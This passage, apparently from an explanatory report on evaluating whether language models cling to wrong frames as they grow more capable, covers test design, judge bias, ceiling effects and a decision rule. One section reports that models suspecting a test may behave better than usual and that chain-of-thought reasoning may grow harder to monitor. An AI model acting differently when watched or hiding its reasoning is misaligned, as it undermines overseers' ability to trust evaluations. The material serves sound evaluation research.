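Rewordings of one question aren't independent items either. Kaplan wrote six versions of each question and found that the answers to them were similar enough to multiply the variance of a comparison by up to three. In the worst case, his 180 prompts gave as much information as about 60 independent ones. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles both repeated runs and pairing by question.

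### How the comparison can go wrong

Classic anchoring and framing scenarios appear in textbooks, so a model may have learned them during training. Newer models have had more chance to do so, which could create a false trend between generations. One sign of prior exposure is that the model names the bias or the original experiment in its chain of thought. Another is that its score changes when the tester rewrites the setting and the numbers but keeps the logic.

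A thinking limit may have little effect on how much a model thinks, as the token counts in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* showed. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,188 tokens even with a limit of zero, and the service that passed on Kraishan's requests converted GPT-5.1's limits into effort settings. If token counts barely change between settings, the limits aren't controlling how much the model thinks. The analysis should use measured token counts instead of the limits.

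The model that judges the answers may share the bias being measured. If it is also swayed by the misleading frame, it will mark an entrenched answer as reasonable. A judge's errors largely cancel when it grades one model before and after a change, but they may not cancel when it compares models from different developers, because a judge can give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. If judges from different families rank the models differently, that is a sign of this problem. Kaplan describes his main judge as coming from a different family from both models he tested, but the judge and one of the models are Llamas. A second judge, from DeepSeek, gave similar results.

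Scores can also bunch at the top. In Kaplan's experiment, 97% of the reference model's replies received the highest mark of 7, which left almost no room to detect an improvement. If two strong models both abandon wrong frames 98% of the time, their equal scores may only mean that the items are too easy. The tester should try items on a model outside the comparison and keep those on which it abandons the wrong frame about 20 to 80% of the time.

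Models that suspect they are being tested may behave better than usual, and larger models are better at recognising tests, according to work that Kaplan cites. Kaplan's questions scored 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test, but the most test-like ones did not give different results. In some conditions, 75% of questions led the model to mention being tested, compared with 11–15% normally. A tester can check whether suspicion affects the results by writing a realistic and an obviously artificial version of each item. If the gap in results between the two versions widens with capability, suspicion could explain some of the trend.

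We can't rule this out by reading the chain of thought, because written reasoning may not show all of a model's reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) also expect the chain of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

A null test helps catch faults in the procedure. The tester runs one model twice and compares the results as if they came from two models. About one comparison in 20 should appear significant by chance, and 2 out of 40 did in Kaplan's main test. He also found differences of up to 3 points between servers running the same model, so all the models should run on the same setup where possible.

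### A small set of tests and a decision rule

The test set should cover all four sources of a frame and include right frames as well as wrong ones:

| Source of the frame | Items with a wrong frame | Items with a right frame |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user blames the network code, and a log then points clearly to storage | The user blames the right code, and the log contains an unrelated warning |
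| Training | A famous puzzle has one change that makes the usual answer wrong | The puzzle has a change that doesn't affect the answer |
| First answer | The model's earlier turn contains a wrong answer, and a tool that is right 95% of the time contradicts it | The earlier turn contains a right answer, and a tool no better than chance contradicts it |
| Working hypothesis | An agent starts from an idea that is bound to fail | An agent starts from a sound idea and gets one misleadingly poor result |

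A fresh copy of each model should also answer every item without the frame. For the famous puzzles, it answers a disguised version.

For the first three sources, 100 items of each kind with ten runs each would be enough to detect a 10-point difference between two models, under the assumptions above. Agent tasks cost much more to run. With 30 tasks of each kind and three runs each, the test would reliably detect only differences of about 23 points or more, so the tester should state that limit in advance.

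The tester should also fix the decision rule before running anything. A rate counts as rising or falling if it changes by at least 10 points across the range of capability and the 95% interval for the change excludes zero. Otherwise, it counts as steady if the 90% interval for the change lies entirely within 10 points of zero. A result that isn't significant doesn't count as steady for that reason alone, because the test may have been too small to detect a change. For agent tasks, both 10-point thresholds become 23 points.

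| Correction rate | Wrongful change rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Entrenchment grows with capability |
| Rises | Steady or falls | Entrenchment shrinks with capability |
| Steady | Any | No meaningful change in entrenchment |
| Falls | Falls | Undecided: the models change all their answers less |
| Rises | Rises | Undecided: the models give way more readily |
| Falls | Rises | Undecided: the models weigh evidence less well |
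| Too uncertain to classify | Any | Undecided |

The result is also undecided if the correction rate is clear but the wrongful change rate is too uncertain to classify. When both rates fall, the tester can distinguish entrenchment from slow updating in general by adding strong evidence in favour of each frame.

The tester should apply the rule separately to size, reasoning training, thinking time and generation. A general claim about any one of these kinds of capability should require the same conclusion for at least three of the four sources and the opposite conclusion for none. Four sources and four kinds of capability give 16 chances to find a trend in the correction rate, and about one would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone.
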